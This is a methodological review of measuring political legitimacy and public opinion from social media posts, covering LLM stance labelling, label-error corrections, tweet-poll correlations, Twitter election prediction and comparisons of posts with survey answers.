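On English texts, the small fine-tuned model did slightly better than GPT-5.6. This gives some support to *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), which prefers fine-tuning a small model but relies on comparisons with LLMs as old as Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. The two strongest LLMs were well ahead on the Chinese conversations, where a reply might make sense only in light of earlier messages and the targets were ones the fine-tuned model had not seen in training.

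In the Chinese conversations, every prompted model did worse when the target was a whole claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6 scored 78.0 on noun phrases and 70.7 on claims. In a study of legitimacy, a noun-phrase target might be "the court", and a claim might be "the court had no right to decide this". GPT-5.6 also scored 83 for "favour" and 79 for "against", but only 59 for "neutral", the label for texts with no clear stance. Most posts about a court probably make no claim about its right to decide, so a program that assigns a stance to such posts could badly inflate the number counted as taking a position.

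These scores may understate what LLMs can do. Li and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and sent GPT-5.6 up to 100 texts at a time, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. But the test included no questions about anyone's right to rule, so even a much higher score would not show whether LLMs can identify views about legitimacy in a text.

Models' own political leanings are another possible source of error. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which measures the political stance of LLM-written answers, argues that a model's leanings cannot be separated from its labels on contested topics. It therefore takes a majority vote of three models, one each from China, the European Union and the United States. Voting removes errors that only one model makes, but not errors that the models share. Posts that make several claims can also be hard to judge. *Whose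 Side Are You On?* (2026), which studies how LLMs react to politicians' posts, found that asking for a direct response to such posts did not always give a clear result, so its prompts have the model identify the post's main stance first.

### Labels for claims about legitimacy

Even a perfect stance classifier would group a critic who accepts a court's authority with a protester who wants to shut the court down. Some researchers have defined narrower categories, with varying success. *An efficient approach to identifying anti-government sentiment on Twitter during Michigan protests* (Nguyen and Gokhale, 2022) uses tweets about two protests against the state's COVID-19 lockdown. Its "anti-government" category includes tweets that call the governor a dictator, but also tweets that insult her, praise the protesters' disruptive tactics or doubt that the virus is serious. Someone can doubt that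 the virus is serious and still think a governor has the right to order a lockdown. The paper also combines supportive and neutral tweets into one category, partly because the annotators found it hard to tell them apart.

Their classifiers reached an F1 of 0.82 and were right about 85% of the time. That is only about 10 percentage points better than a program that never flagged anything, because about three-quarters of the tweets were not anti-government. These scores measure only how well a program can reproduce the category, regardless of what the category means.

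Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan (2025) come much closer in *The Enemy from Within*. They study political delegitimisation, which they define as symbolic attacks on the legitimacy of political actors and distinguish from rudeness and opposition. They count a call to investigate an Israeli politician for betraying the state as delegitimising, but not a sentence that condemns a budget as negligent and dangerous. Three annotators agreed well on this distinction, and the team labelled 10,410 Hebrew sentences from parliamentary speeches, politicians' Facebook posts and news articles. About a quarter of the sentences flagged by the best classifier were false alarms (precision 0.76), and it missed more than a quarter of the real cases (recall 0.71).

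This shows that a program can learn something narrower than stance. However, the category also includes ridicule and insulting nicknames, and saying that a rival politician has no place in public life is different from saying that the state has no right to rule. In the 642 cases that Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan examined in detail, only about a quarter of the attacks targeted an institution.

The most detailed scheme for institutions is older and relies on human readers. *Legitimation Discourses in Four Western Democracies* describes how a team at the University of Bremen coded 3,924 statements from newspapers published in 2004 in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. For each statement, they recorded the object (such as parliament or the political system), whether the evaluation was positive or negative, and the standard behind it (such as accountability, legality or effectiveness).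 Pairs of coders agreed 96% of the time on whether an evaluation was positive or negative, 84% on the object and 80% on the standard. They agreed least on the standard, which records why a writer approved or disapproved and so separates legitimacy from satisfaction. Three members of the team reported in a working paper that they found little evidence that nation states were suffering a pervasive loss of legitimacy (Hurrelmann, Krell-Laluhová and Schneider, 2005).

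To avoid reading too much into a text, the Bremen coders left out statements that might be ironic, forecasts, judgements about the past and demands such as "we need a more democratic judiciary". If a sentence called federalism inefficient but representative, they split it into one negative and one positive statement.

They also used word lists to find paragraphs worth reading. In a check of 202 of their articles, this search missed 83 paragraphs that contained a relevant statement, or 22% of all such paragraphs in the sample. These were 1.8% of the paragraphs without a search word, a share the team considered low. The true loss was probably larger than 22%, since the check covered only articles that the search had already found.

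A codebook for perceived legitimacy could borrow these rules and distinguish more sharply between types of claim. The sketch below is original to this report.

| Field | Options | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Political system, institution, current leaders, single decision | Choose what the author is judging, which may differ from what the post mentions most |
| Claim | Right to rule, procedure, performance | "Right to rule" needs a statement about whether the target may decide or whether people must obey; complaints about unfair steps are "procedure", and complaints about results are "performance" |
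| Direction | Positive, negative | Split a mixed post into separate claims |
| No judgement | Yes, no | Choose "yes" for news, questions, unclear jokes and posts that make no evaluation of the target |

Under these rules, "Two years to hear one rent case. Pathetic." is a negative claim about the court's performance. "They never let the tenants speak" is a negative claim about procedure, and becomes a claim about the right to rule only if the author adds something like "so this ruling doesn't bind anyone". Coders mark the sarcastic post about voting as "no judgement" unless the rest of the conversation makes its meaning clear. This misses some real denials of legitimacy, but guessing would add an unknown number of false ones.

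### What label errors do to a total

Errors in labels do not simply cancel out. Suppose a program looks for posts that deny a government's right to rule. Its sensitivity is the share of these posts that it finds, and its specificity is the share of all other posts that it correctly leaves alone. Then

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If 20% of posts really are denials, sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.80, the program correctly flags 17% of all posts. It also flags a fifth of the other 80%, which adds 16%. The observed share is therefore 33%, and almost half of it consists of false alarms. Solving the equation for the true share gives a correction:

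true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this case it is (0.33 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65, or 20%.

The correction can be large when denials are rare. Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan's reported results imply that their classifier has a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of about 0.95. It flagged an average of 6.6% of sentences in Israeli parliamentary speeches up to 2019 and 9.8% from then until 2023. The formula corrects these shares to roughly 2% and 7%, so delegitimising sentences would be rarer than reported but would have increased more steeply. Yet if specificity were 0.93, the formula would put the earlier share below zero. The classifier's specificity for speeches could well differ from 0.95, because most of the labelled sentences came from Facebook.

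The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone. Suppose 20% of posts by both older and younger users are denials, and sensitivity is 0.85 for both groups, but specificity is 0.90 for older users and 0.80 for younger ones, who use more sarcasm. The observed shares are then 25% and 33%. A researcher who corrects both with the average specificity of 0.85 gets 14% and 26%. If the groups are the same size, the overall figure is still right, but the correction leaves a false gap of 11 points between the groups.

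Error rates can also change over time, and for legitimacy they are likely to change when accuracy matters most. After the ruling on the rent law, furious posts from people who still accept the court will become more common, and a program can easily mistake these for denials. If specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70 while the true share of denials stays at 20%, the observed share rises from 33% to 41%. Correcting the 41% with the old error rates gives 32%, so the court appears to have lost legitimacy although the share of denials has not changed.

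### Repairing a total with hand labels

Checking a random sample of the same posts by hand is more reliable. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which takes this approach and assumes nothing about the program's error rates.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 posts and the program flags 3,300 of them as denials of legitimacy. She picks 500 posts at random and has experts label them without seeing the program's answers. Comparing the two sets of labels reveals 80 false alarms and 15 missed denials. Since the sample is one-twentieth of the collection, the program probably made about 1,600 false alarms and missed about 300 denials overall. The corrected count is 3,300 − 1,600 + 300 = 2,000, or 20% of the posts.

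The same calculation works post by post:

corrected label = prediction + (hand label − prediction) / chance of selection

The second part applies only to posts with a hand label. All others keep their predictions. If 1 means a denial and 0 means anything else, a false alarm in the sample gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19, and a missed denial gets 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.05 = 20. These numbers are meaningless for a single post, but their average is an unbiased estimate of the true share. Researchers can also use them in a regression, for example to compare regions, and the method gives valid margins of error. To get more hand labels from a small region or from flagged posts, they can sample those posts at a higher rate, as long as they know every post's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero.

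Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea. To estimate a simple share, it takes the average of the program's labels and adds the average difference between hand labels and machine labels in the hand-labelled sample.

In the example, the 500 hand labels alone would also have given an estimate of 20%, since experts found 100 denials. The machine labels are useful only if they make the estimate more precise, and labels this inaccurate do not when they go straight into the formula. Egami and colleagues therefore first train a model to predict the hand label from the machine label and other information about the post. They split the posts into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups, so that no post's hand label affects its own prediction. By the usual variance formulas, this would make the estimate in the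 example about as precise as one from 700 hand labels alone.

Egami and colleagues found similarly modest gains on real data. In one test with 500 texts about misinformation, an LLM's labels were right 78% of the time, but the share estimated from them was off by 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true share in 95% of trials, but did so in 0.6%. After correction with 100 hand labels, the intervals contained it in 96% of trials. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone.

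The method depends on correct hand labels, and annotators can misread what a post's author meant. It also needs the whole collection of posts before sampling begins. Hand labels from last month cannot guarantee a valid correction for posts about next month's ruling, so anyone who wants to follow legitimacy over time has to keep labelling new posts.

### How model and prompt choices change conclusions

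Without such a correction, the choice of model and prompt can decide what a study finds. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from these choices, whether researchers make them in good faith or to get the answer they want. The team had 18 LLMs produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published research. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to describe content moderation as a problem. They tested each one with hand labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

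Conclusions based on the best models' labels were wrong about 31% of the time. For the smallest models, the figure was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels. These figures give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. When the hand labels showed no difference, GPT-4o found one 26% of the time. When the hand labels showed a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time.

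The figure of 31% partly reflects a strict definition of error. A result counts as wrong if it narrowly reaches statistical significance with hand labels and narrowly misses it with machine labels, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. The newest models would probably do better than GPT-4o. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which their annotators disagreed, and posts about legitimacy are likely to include many of those. One task had high accuracy (an F1 of 0.93) but still led to wrong conclusions in half of the cases.

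Deliberate misuse was easy. By choosing among the models and the five to seven prompts for each task, a researcher could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Where there was a real difference, they could have hidden it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, false differences were possible for 70% of those hypotheses where none existed. Someone who wanted to show that a government was losing legitimacy could therefore try a few prompts and report only the one that gave that result, and readers could not tell. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results for every combination they test.

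They also found that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical model explained. Wording may still affect errors, because the model explained only 15% of the variation overall. Its only measures of prompt design were how detailed a prompt was and whether it included examples, so it could not capture the effect of a simple paraphrase.

With only 100 hand labels and no LLM labels, the rate of false differences was around 10%, compared with at least 30% when researchers mixed hand labels with uncorrected LLM labels. Correction methods lowered the rate to about the intended 5%, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. Using 1,000 hand labels alone reduced the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%, which was lower on average than with any method that used an LLM. Few researchers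 seem to take such precautions. Of the 85 papers in the team's literature review that recommended LLMs for labelling, 48 did not address validation.

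## How text measures compare with survey answers

Researchers can use hand labels to check whether a program classifies posts as human readers would, but not whether the people posting hold the views those readers attribute to them. Checking that requires evidence from outside the text, and researchers have mostly used surveys. The easier method is to compare a daily or monthly average from text with a poll's average for the same period. The harder method is to compare each person's posts with that person's survey answers.

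### Tweets and polls in 2008 and 2009

O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) made a comparison in *From Tweets to Polls* that later researchers kept returning to. They collected a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009, picked out those with a keyword such as "jobs" or "obama", and checked them against a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. A tweet counted as positive if it had any positive word and negative if it had any negative word, so it could be both. Each day's score was the number of positive tweets divided by the number of negative ones.

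This method misreads many tweets. Its word list includes the noun "will" as a mildly positive word, so it counted thousands of tweets as positive because they contained the verb. O'Connor and colleagues expected such errors to cancel out over many tweets, but noted that they might not if some groups write in dialects that are harder to analyse.

The daily scores varied much more than polls do, so the researchers replaced each day's score with the average of the past 15 or 30 days. With a 15-day average, the tone of "jobs" tweets correlated at 0.73 with Gallup's daily index of economic confidence. With a 30-day average, and with the tweets shifted to come before the poll, the correlation rose to 0.79. The highest correlation with the University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, a monthly telephone survey, was 0.64, for tweets from a 30-day period that ended 50 days before the poll.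 The tone of "obama" tweets correlated at about 0.73 with approval of President Obama during 2009.

Other comparisons failed, and some of these failures cast doubt on the successes. Tweets containing "job" correlated with Gallup's index at only 0.10 and tweets containing "economy" at 0.07, though both words seem at least as relevant as "jobs". The tone of "obama" tweets in 2008 did not correlate with Obama's standing in the election polls (−0.08). The number of tweets mentioning Obama did correlate with his polls (0.79), but the number mentioning his opponent, John McCain, correlated with Obama's polls almost as strongly (0.74). Both counts probably reflected the amount of election news.

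The tweets also added little to what the polls already showed. A forecast of Gallup's index based on tweets from a month earlier correlated with the actual index at 0.775. A forecast based on the index's own value a month earlier did slightly better, at 0.804, and a forecast using both reached 0.810. O'Connor and colleagues still concluded that text could supplement polling or even replace it.

### The German election of 2009

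An election is a better test than a poll in one respect, because it ends with a count of actual votes. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) collected 104,003 tweets about German parties and politicians between 13 August and 19 September 2009, before the federal election on 27 September. They reported that the number of tweets mentioning a party reflected its share of the vote. The count ignored tone, so a tweet attacking the Social Democrats counted towards their share. The six parties' shares of mentions differed from their vote shares by an average of 1.65 percentage points, which Tumasjan and colleagues considered close to the accuracy of election polls. They also found that a small number of heavy users dominated the discussion, which makes the match more surprising.

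Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated Tumasjan and colleagues' analysis with tweets they had collected themselves. For the same parties and dates, their average error was 1.51 points, so the original result was not a counting mistake. They then added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which had many supporters online and which Tumasjan and colleagues had left out without saying why.

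| Party | Share of votes (%) | Share of Twitter mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (CDU) | 28.4 | 18.6 |
| Christian Social Union (CSU) | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 24.0 | 14.7 |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| The Left | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Greens | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Pirate Party | 2.1 | 34.8 |

With the Pirates included, the average error exceeds 9 points. As Jungherr and colleagues point out, people knew largely from opinion polls that the Pirates would not enter parliament. A method that excludes the party for that reason depends on polls, so it can't replace them.

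The error also depended on which dates were included. When Jungherr and colleagues extended the period to election day, the average error for the original six parties rose from 1.51 to 2.13 points. When they used only the last three days of the original period, it was 3.34 points. One would expect tweets from just before a vote to predict the result better than tweets from six weeks earlier. Tumasjan and colleagues gave no reason for stopping eight days before the election.

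*A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data* (Gayo-Avello, 2013) found similar problems across the field. Every "prediction" it reviewed was published after the election, so the researchers were describing how they could have predicted a result they already knew. Researchers also tend to publish successes and not failures, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. Simple methods gave inconsistent results when others repeated them, and nobody had properly tested the common belief that large amounts of data make up for spam, bots and jokes. Work on general opinion was not much more encouraging. Gayo-Avello cites a Pew Research report in which reactions on Twitter often differed from polls but were sometimes more liberal and sometimes more conservative, so no fixed correction would have helped.

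These disputes were easy to settle because anyone could look up how many votes the Pirates got. There is no similar count of the people who think a court has the right to decide. If a court's most committed opponents wrote a third of all posts about it, as the Pirates' supporters may have done in the German case, a researcher would have no official result to check the posts against.

### Whether the match with economic confidence lasted

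Several years later, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues at the University of Michigan and other universities returned to the "jobs" tweets. They had already confirmed the relationship with consumer confidence in data up to 2011, but it vanished when they added later years. In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, they tried to recover it. They first repeated the original analysis for 2008 and 2009 with a different collection of tweets and got a correlation of 0.65, almost exactly the original figure.

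Next the researchers sorted the tweets by subject, on the reasonable assumption that tweets about Steve Jobs were hiding the signal from tweets about employment. Contrary to their expectations, job advertisements matched consumer confidence best, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was only 0.17 for tweets about news and politics, and −0.23 for tweets about people's own jobs. For irrelevant tweets it was 0.42 in one of the paper's tables and 0.19 in another, both higher than for news and politics. The correlation for advertisements fell to −0.24 when the researchers calculated the daily score in another way, so it is not very convincing to explain the match by saying that firms hire more in good times.

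The choice of formula affected the main result just as much. O'Connor and colleagues had divided the number of positive tweets by the number of negative ones. When Conrad and colleagues instead subtracted negative tweets from positive ones and divided by all tweets, the correlation for the full collection dropped from 0.65 to 0.00. Dividing positive tweets by the sum of positive and negative ones gave 0.48. This last formula ranks days in the same order as the original, so 0.48 differs from 0.65 only because the two formulas space the days' scores differently.

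They also calculated the correlation separately for each year, using three ways of scoring tone: the original word list, VADER and another program called TextBlob. The data for 2014 end in June.

| Scoring method | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word list | 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| VADER | −0.18 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
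| TextBlob | −0.45 | 0.39 | −0.44 | 0.37 | 0.23 | −0.21 | 0.07 |

The correlations fluctuate from the beginning, whereas they should have declined over time if Twitter had gradually become less representative or filled up with advertising. Conrad and colleagues conclude that there was probably never a relationship. The word list gives a positive correlation in six of the seven years, so a weak link remains possible, but the two other programs do so in only four years each, about what chance would produce.

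### Why two unrelated series can agree

A correlation of 0.65 over two years between consumer confidence and the tone of tweets could arise by chance. Both series drift, so each day is not a separate piece of evidence, and two series that drift in the same direction will correlate whether or not they are related.

In an invented example, trust in a court falls over eight months because of a scandal. Over the same months, the share of supportive posts falls because the platform has changed its feed to favour arguments.

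| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the court (%) | 60 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 56 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Supportive posts (%) | 40 | 41 | 38 | 39 | 36 | 37 | 34 | 35 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.69, even though trust and support in posts move in opposite directions every month. The correlation arises only because both rows end lower than they began. The match O'Connor and colleagues found between tweets and presidential approval may be partly due to a similar shared decline, since Obama's approval fell steadily for most of 2009 and the tone of the tweets generally fell as well.

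Smoothing makes it even harder to tell when two series are unrelated, because it removes the short-term movements that would show this and keeps the long-term ones. It also leaves fewer independent observations than the number of days suggests, because 30-day averages for consecutive days share 29 days of data.

One remedy is to count how often the two series move in the same direction from one period to the next. Conrad and colleagues did this for 2008 and 2009. Tweets and confidence moved together on 47% of days and in 52% of weeks, about as often as expected by chance. The monthly figure was 70%, but it was based on only 23 changes. It dropped to 61% when the team started each month on the second day instead of the first.

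Another remedy is a placebo test, in which researchers repeat the analysis with words that should have no connection with the poll. Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, compared the tone of tweets containing "Trump" with President Trump's approval ratings from January 2017 to August 2019. They tried every smoothing period from 1 to 45 days and every shift of up to 30 days in either direction, 2,745 combinations in all. The best gave a correlation of 0.52. They then did the same for 497 ordinary words and symbols from a random sample of tweets. About 4.6% of these had a stronger correlation with his approval than "Trump" did, including "wanted", "enough" and "17".

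So the word "Trump" did better than most unrelated words, but not by much, and Ferg and colleagues consider the signal very weak at best. They had more success when they followed a fixed group of 4,189 politically active users rather than everyone who used a word. Around the 2016 presidential election, they found signs of a real political reaction in how often the group's Democrats and Republicans tweeted and in the tone of their tweets. Following a fixed group avoids one of the main problems with totals, because events change who is writing. But finding a clear reaction to one of the largest political events of the decade doesn't show that the method can track opinion continuously.

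Matching text and survey totals over time works particularly badly for legitimacy. Diffuse support tends to change slowly, as the German panel in Menzner and Schweizer's study suggests, so a few years of surveys may show little more than a gradual trend. Platforms also change slowly, as users come and go and companies adjust what they show. If trust measured from posts and trust measured by surveys both decline over five years, that is therefore weak evidence that the posts track public trust. The evidence would be stronger if both measures dropped and recovered in the same months, several times over.

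### The same people in both sources

Comparing totals also can't show why text measures and surveys disagree. People who post may differ from those who don't, or people may write things that differ from how they answer a survey. To separate these explanations, researchers need posts and survey answers from the same people.

*Who's Tweeting About the President* (2020) questions whether a match between individuals is necessary. Bots and company accounts have no opinions for a survey to record, but they may share news in ways that reflect what the wider public is paying attention to, so totals that include them might still track survey results. This is a fair point if the only aim is to forecast the next survey. But someone who wants to say what people believe needs a reason to think that posts and beliefs are connected, especially since a coincidental match could end whenever a platform changes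 its rules.

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) used a large online survey of Americans that ran from April 2020 to February 2021. About 14% of respondents gave a Twitter name, and roughly half of the 15,160 valid accounts had tweeted at least once. The team chose four topics that both the survey and the tweets covered: Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines. They used respondents' survey answers to classify them as for, against or neutral on each topic. For example, people who voted for Joe Biden counted as anti-Trump, and those saying they were extremely unlikely to get vaccinated counted as anti-vaccine.

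They then sampled similar numbers of people with each view, and similar numbers who tweeted a little, moderately or a lot. They took one tweet per person on each topic, which gave 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people. Two of the researchers read each tweet without knowing the survey answers, judged its author's stance, and recorded how confident they were. A third settled disagreements. Because people labelled the tweets, the results show roughly how well a program would do if it reproduced careful human stance labels.

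Readers identified some views well from people's tweets. When people said in the survey that they were against Trump, for masks, for vaccines, or strongly for or against lockdowns, readers almost always gave their tweets the same label. When readers judged someone to be pro-Trump or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns, the person's survey answer matched more than 90% of the time, excluding neutral answers.

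Readings in the other direction were much less reliable. About 25% of the people whom readers judged anti-Trump had given a pro-Trump answer in the survey, and about 30% of those judged pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer. These figures leave out neutral answers, and they are not rates for Twitter as a whole because the team deliberately sampled each view about equally.

Suppose a sample contains 100 Biden voters and 100 Trump voters, and readers recognise all the Biden voters. If a quarter of the people who appear to oppose Trump actually voted for him, readers must have misread about 33 of the 100 Trump voters. Among the survey's respondents with a valid Twitter name, 60% were for Biden and 32% for Trump, so Trump had 35% of those who favoured either candidate. If readers misread a third of his voters in this group, he would appear to have only 23%. The errors would not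 cancel out, because the mistakes in this study consistently made people look more liberal than their survey answers did.

Readers of the tweets correctly identified close to 0% of the neutral survey answers on all four topics. Everyone in the sample had tweeted about the topic, but neutral people's tweets looked as if they had taken a side. This is partly because someone who was "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated counted as neutral, and reading such a person's tweet as pro-vaccine is hardly a serious mistake. The comparison also left out tweets for which a reader had no confidence at all, which probably included many without a clear stance. Even so, a researcher with only the tweets would have seen almost entirely supporters and opponents, while the survey put 44% of respondents in the middle on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns.

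### Three explanations for the mismatch

Joseph and colleagues give three reasons why tweets and survey answers differ, the first of which is timing. Most of the surveys about masks were in May and June 2020, while official advice was still changing, but most tweets about masks came from July onwards, when masks had become a partisan issue. Tweets about vaccines became common in November 2020, as distribution began, and many were about getting vaccinated. Some of the people who wrote them had said in the survey months earlier that they would refuse the vaccine, and had since changed their minds.

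The second reason is that tweets and survey answers can share a topic but be about different things. Survey respondents said whether they approved of closing restaurants or cancelling large events. On Twitter, 6.4% of the tweets about lockdowns mentioned homeschooling, mostly from exhausted parents, many of whom still thought the lockdown necessary. People also usually choose to tweet when something has happened, whereas researchers set the date of a survey. And people may give survey answers that they would not share with their followers. Because Twitter's users lean left, Joseph and colleagues suspect that this reluctance explains some of the liberal tilt in the errors.

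Measurement error is the third reason, and it affects both sources. Survey respondents may give someone else's Twitter name, and the researchers had to choose the boundary between "neutral" and "for". The two readers sometimes had little information to judge from. Their agreement was high when at least one of them was very confident, but neither was very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets. Agreement on those tweets was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

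To find out whether changes of mind could explain all the disagreement between tweets and survey answers, the team used data from people who had answered the survey more than once. If people's tweets in October disagree with their survey answers in July only because their opinions changed, then their survey answers in July and October should disagree about as often. The team compared the two rates over intervals of different lengths. Agreement fell somewhat as the interval grew, so time does matter. But at every interval, two survey answers agreed substantially more often than a tweet and a survey answer did.

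This test rules out changing opinions as the only cause, but it doesn't show which of the other causes are responsible. A false Twitter name would lower the agreement between tweets and surveys but not between one survey and the next. The missing neutrals would have the same effect if the comparison included them, as it seems to have done. Each person also contributed only one tweet per topic, and reading fifty might correct some of the mistakes. In a later talk on the same work, *(Mis)alignment Between Stance in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Shugars (2025) suggests that surveys and social media may be measuring fundamentally different things.

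Views about legitimacy are probably more like views about lockdowns than like views about vaccines. Most people either get vaccinated or don't, but someone can accept a court's right to decide rent cases while doubting its right to decide elections and despising the judge who wrote its last ruling. If trained readers struggled to tell tired parents from opponents of lockdown, they will also struggle to tell people who are tired of a court from people who reject it.

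### Organisations that answered twice

Humans read the tweets in that study, but Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, ran a similar comparison using an LLM. They used submissions to the European Commission's public consultation on the plans that became the AI Act. Of 857 submissions, 348 contained both free text and answers to a questionnaire with scales for concern about safety, concern about people's rights and the importance of being able to explain an AI system's decisions. Most came from organisations such as companies, business associations, universities and campaign groups, and only 26 came from EU citizens. The study therefore covers what organisations say about AI rather than what the public thinks of institutions, but it directly tests whether an LLM can recover survey answers from the same respondent's prose.

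The model Qwen3.5 scored each text from 0 to 5 on the same three subjects, in five separate runs. The runs were almost identical, with a reliability above 0.99, but the scores correlated only very weakly with the questionnaire answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights. For a single submission, the text score could plausibly differ from the questionnaire answer by about 4 points out of a possible 5. The model's score for rights also correlated nearly as strongly with the questionnaire's item on explainability (0.16) as with its item on rights.

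The wording is part of the reason. The model had to answer "Does the text talk about safety risks?", whereas respondents said how concerned they were about them. A law firm can write three pages about safety because the draft rules mention it, without being especially worried, and a worried charity may write about something else because it has already ticked the safety box in the questionnaire. A prompt about the strength of concern might have matched the survey answers better. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina tested only one model and one set of questions, so their figures don't set a limit on what LLMs can achieve. But they do show that a program's results can agree almost perfectly across five runs even when it measures the wrong thing.

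The differences between texts and answers were systematic. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put both on a common scale and subtracted the answer scores from the text scores. Business associations had the largest positive gap, at 1.0 standard deviations, meaning their texts ranked much higher for concern than their questionnaire answers did. The gap for public authorities was −0.7. This may be because business associations want to look responsible to regulators, investors and customers, while public authorities do not want to seem alarmist.

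The figures could also have a simpler explanation than strategic intent. When two scores are almost unrelated, the gap between them depends as much on one as on the other. Business associations would have a large positive gap if they wrote average submissions but reported less concern than others in the questionnaire. Their questionnaire answers weren't private either, since the researchers downloaded the submissions from the Commission's website. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina say that their design can't establish strategic intent.

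### A failed survey or a record of what people say

One way to interpret results like these is that a text score is an inaccurate substitute for a survey. If the aim is to learn what people think, their survey answers are the standard, and a text score that differs from them is wrong. Better prompts, more posts per person and shorter gaps between post and survey might reduce the error. Until they do, on this view, nobody should use the text score in place of the survey.

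The second view is that online text has been judged by the wrong standard, because it was never a survey. In *The Expressed Public*, a 2026 dissertation at the University of Michigan, Mao Li argues that social media captures "the statements people choose to make public" more than the opinions they hold. Li uses LLMs to infer who is posting and what stance they take, along with a level of confidence, and then tests whether people who post can represent others who share their opinion. Li finds that participation is selective and depends on events, and that platforms such as Bluesky and Truth Social behave like separate publics. Li therefore treats social media as a measure of political expression, with its own strengths and conditions.

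Batzdorfer and Santagiustina similarly think that how to treat the gap between text measures and survey answers depends on the researcher's aim. The gap is an error if the aim is to learn how concerned an organisation says it is when asked, but a finding if the aim is to learn how organisations present their concerns in public.

The second interpretation has merit, because surveys record belief imperfectly and what people say in public has effects of its own. But it can also become an excuse when a team sets out to measure public opinion, finds no match with surveys and then says it measured expression, without testing that claim. A claim about expression needs evidence that the collection includes most of the relevant posts, that the labels agree with careful readers' judgments, and that the result, unlike the one for the "jobs" tweets, does not change with the formula. The claim also has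 to specify the platform, because if Bluesky and Truth Social are separate publics, their average does not describe any group of people who talk to one another.

Treating online text as a measure of expression supports different claims about legitimacy than treating it as a measure of belief. A researcher who has met the conditions for measuring expression can write that the share of a platform's posts denying a court's right to decide doubled in the week after its ruling. That finding may well matter to a minister who is thinking of ignoring the ruling, and to citizens who wonder whether they are alone in their doubts. But the researcher can't write that the court lost legitimacy in the eyes of the public, because that is a claim about belief, including the beliefs of people who posted nothing.

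Testing how well text reveals belief in an institution's right to rule requires linking people's posts to their survey answers about that belief. Joseph and colleagues asked about a politician and three health measures, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina used questions about AI, so neither study can show how well text reveals this belief. A suitable survey would ask each person, within days of a court ruling, whether they agree with it and whether the government must obey it even if they disagree with it. With their permission, the researchers would then collect everything these people posted about the court that week and record who posted nothing.

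The most useful result would be the share of people who accept the court's authority in the survey but seem to reject it in their posts. The voter who hated the rent law ruling would be among them, even though she was honest in both and never changed her mind.

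## Who posts, and weighting them to match a population

A survey like that would also reach people who don't post, who are the majority when the subject is politics. According to Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media*, a poll of 1,000 US adults in June 2025, 8% often discuss politics on social media and another 33% occasionally do. The rest said they don't, or don't use social media at all. Even fewer people will write about a particular court in a given week.

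Anyone who infers public opinion from posts has to account for the people missing from the data. Collecting more posts does not solve this problem. Weighting the people who post to match the population can solve it, but only under an assumption that is harder to defend for views about legitimacy than for voting.

### Who uses which platform, and who posts there

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026 which platforms they ever use. The table compares the results with those in Pew's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025). The party columns include people who only lean towards a party.

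| Platform | All adults, 2025 (%) | All adults, 2026 (%) | Republicans, 2026 (%) | Democrats, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| Facebook | 71 | 70 | 74 | 68 |
| Instagram | 50 | 51 | 47 | 56 |
| TikTok | 37 | 37 | 33 | 42 |
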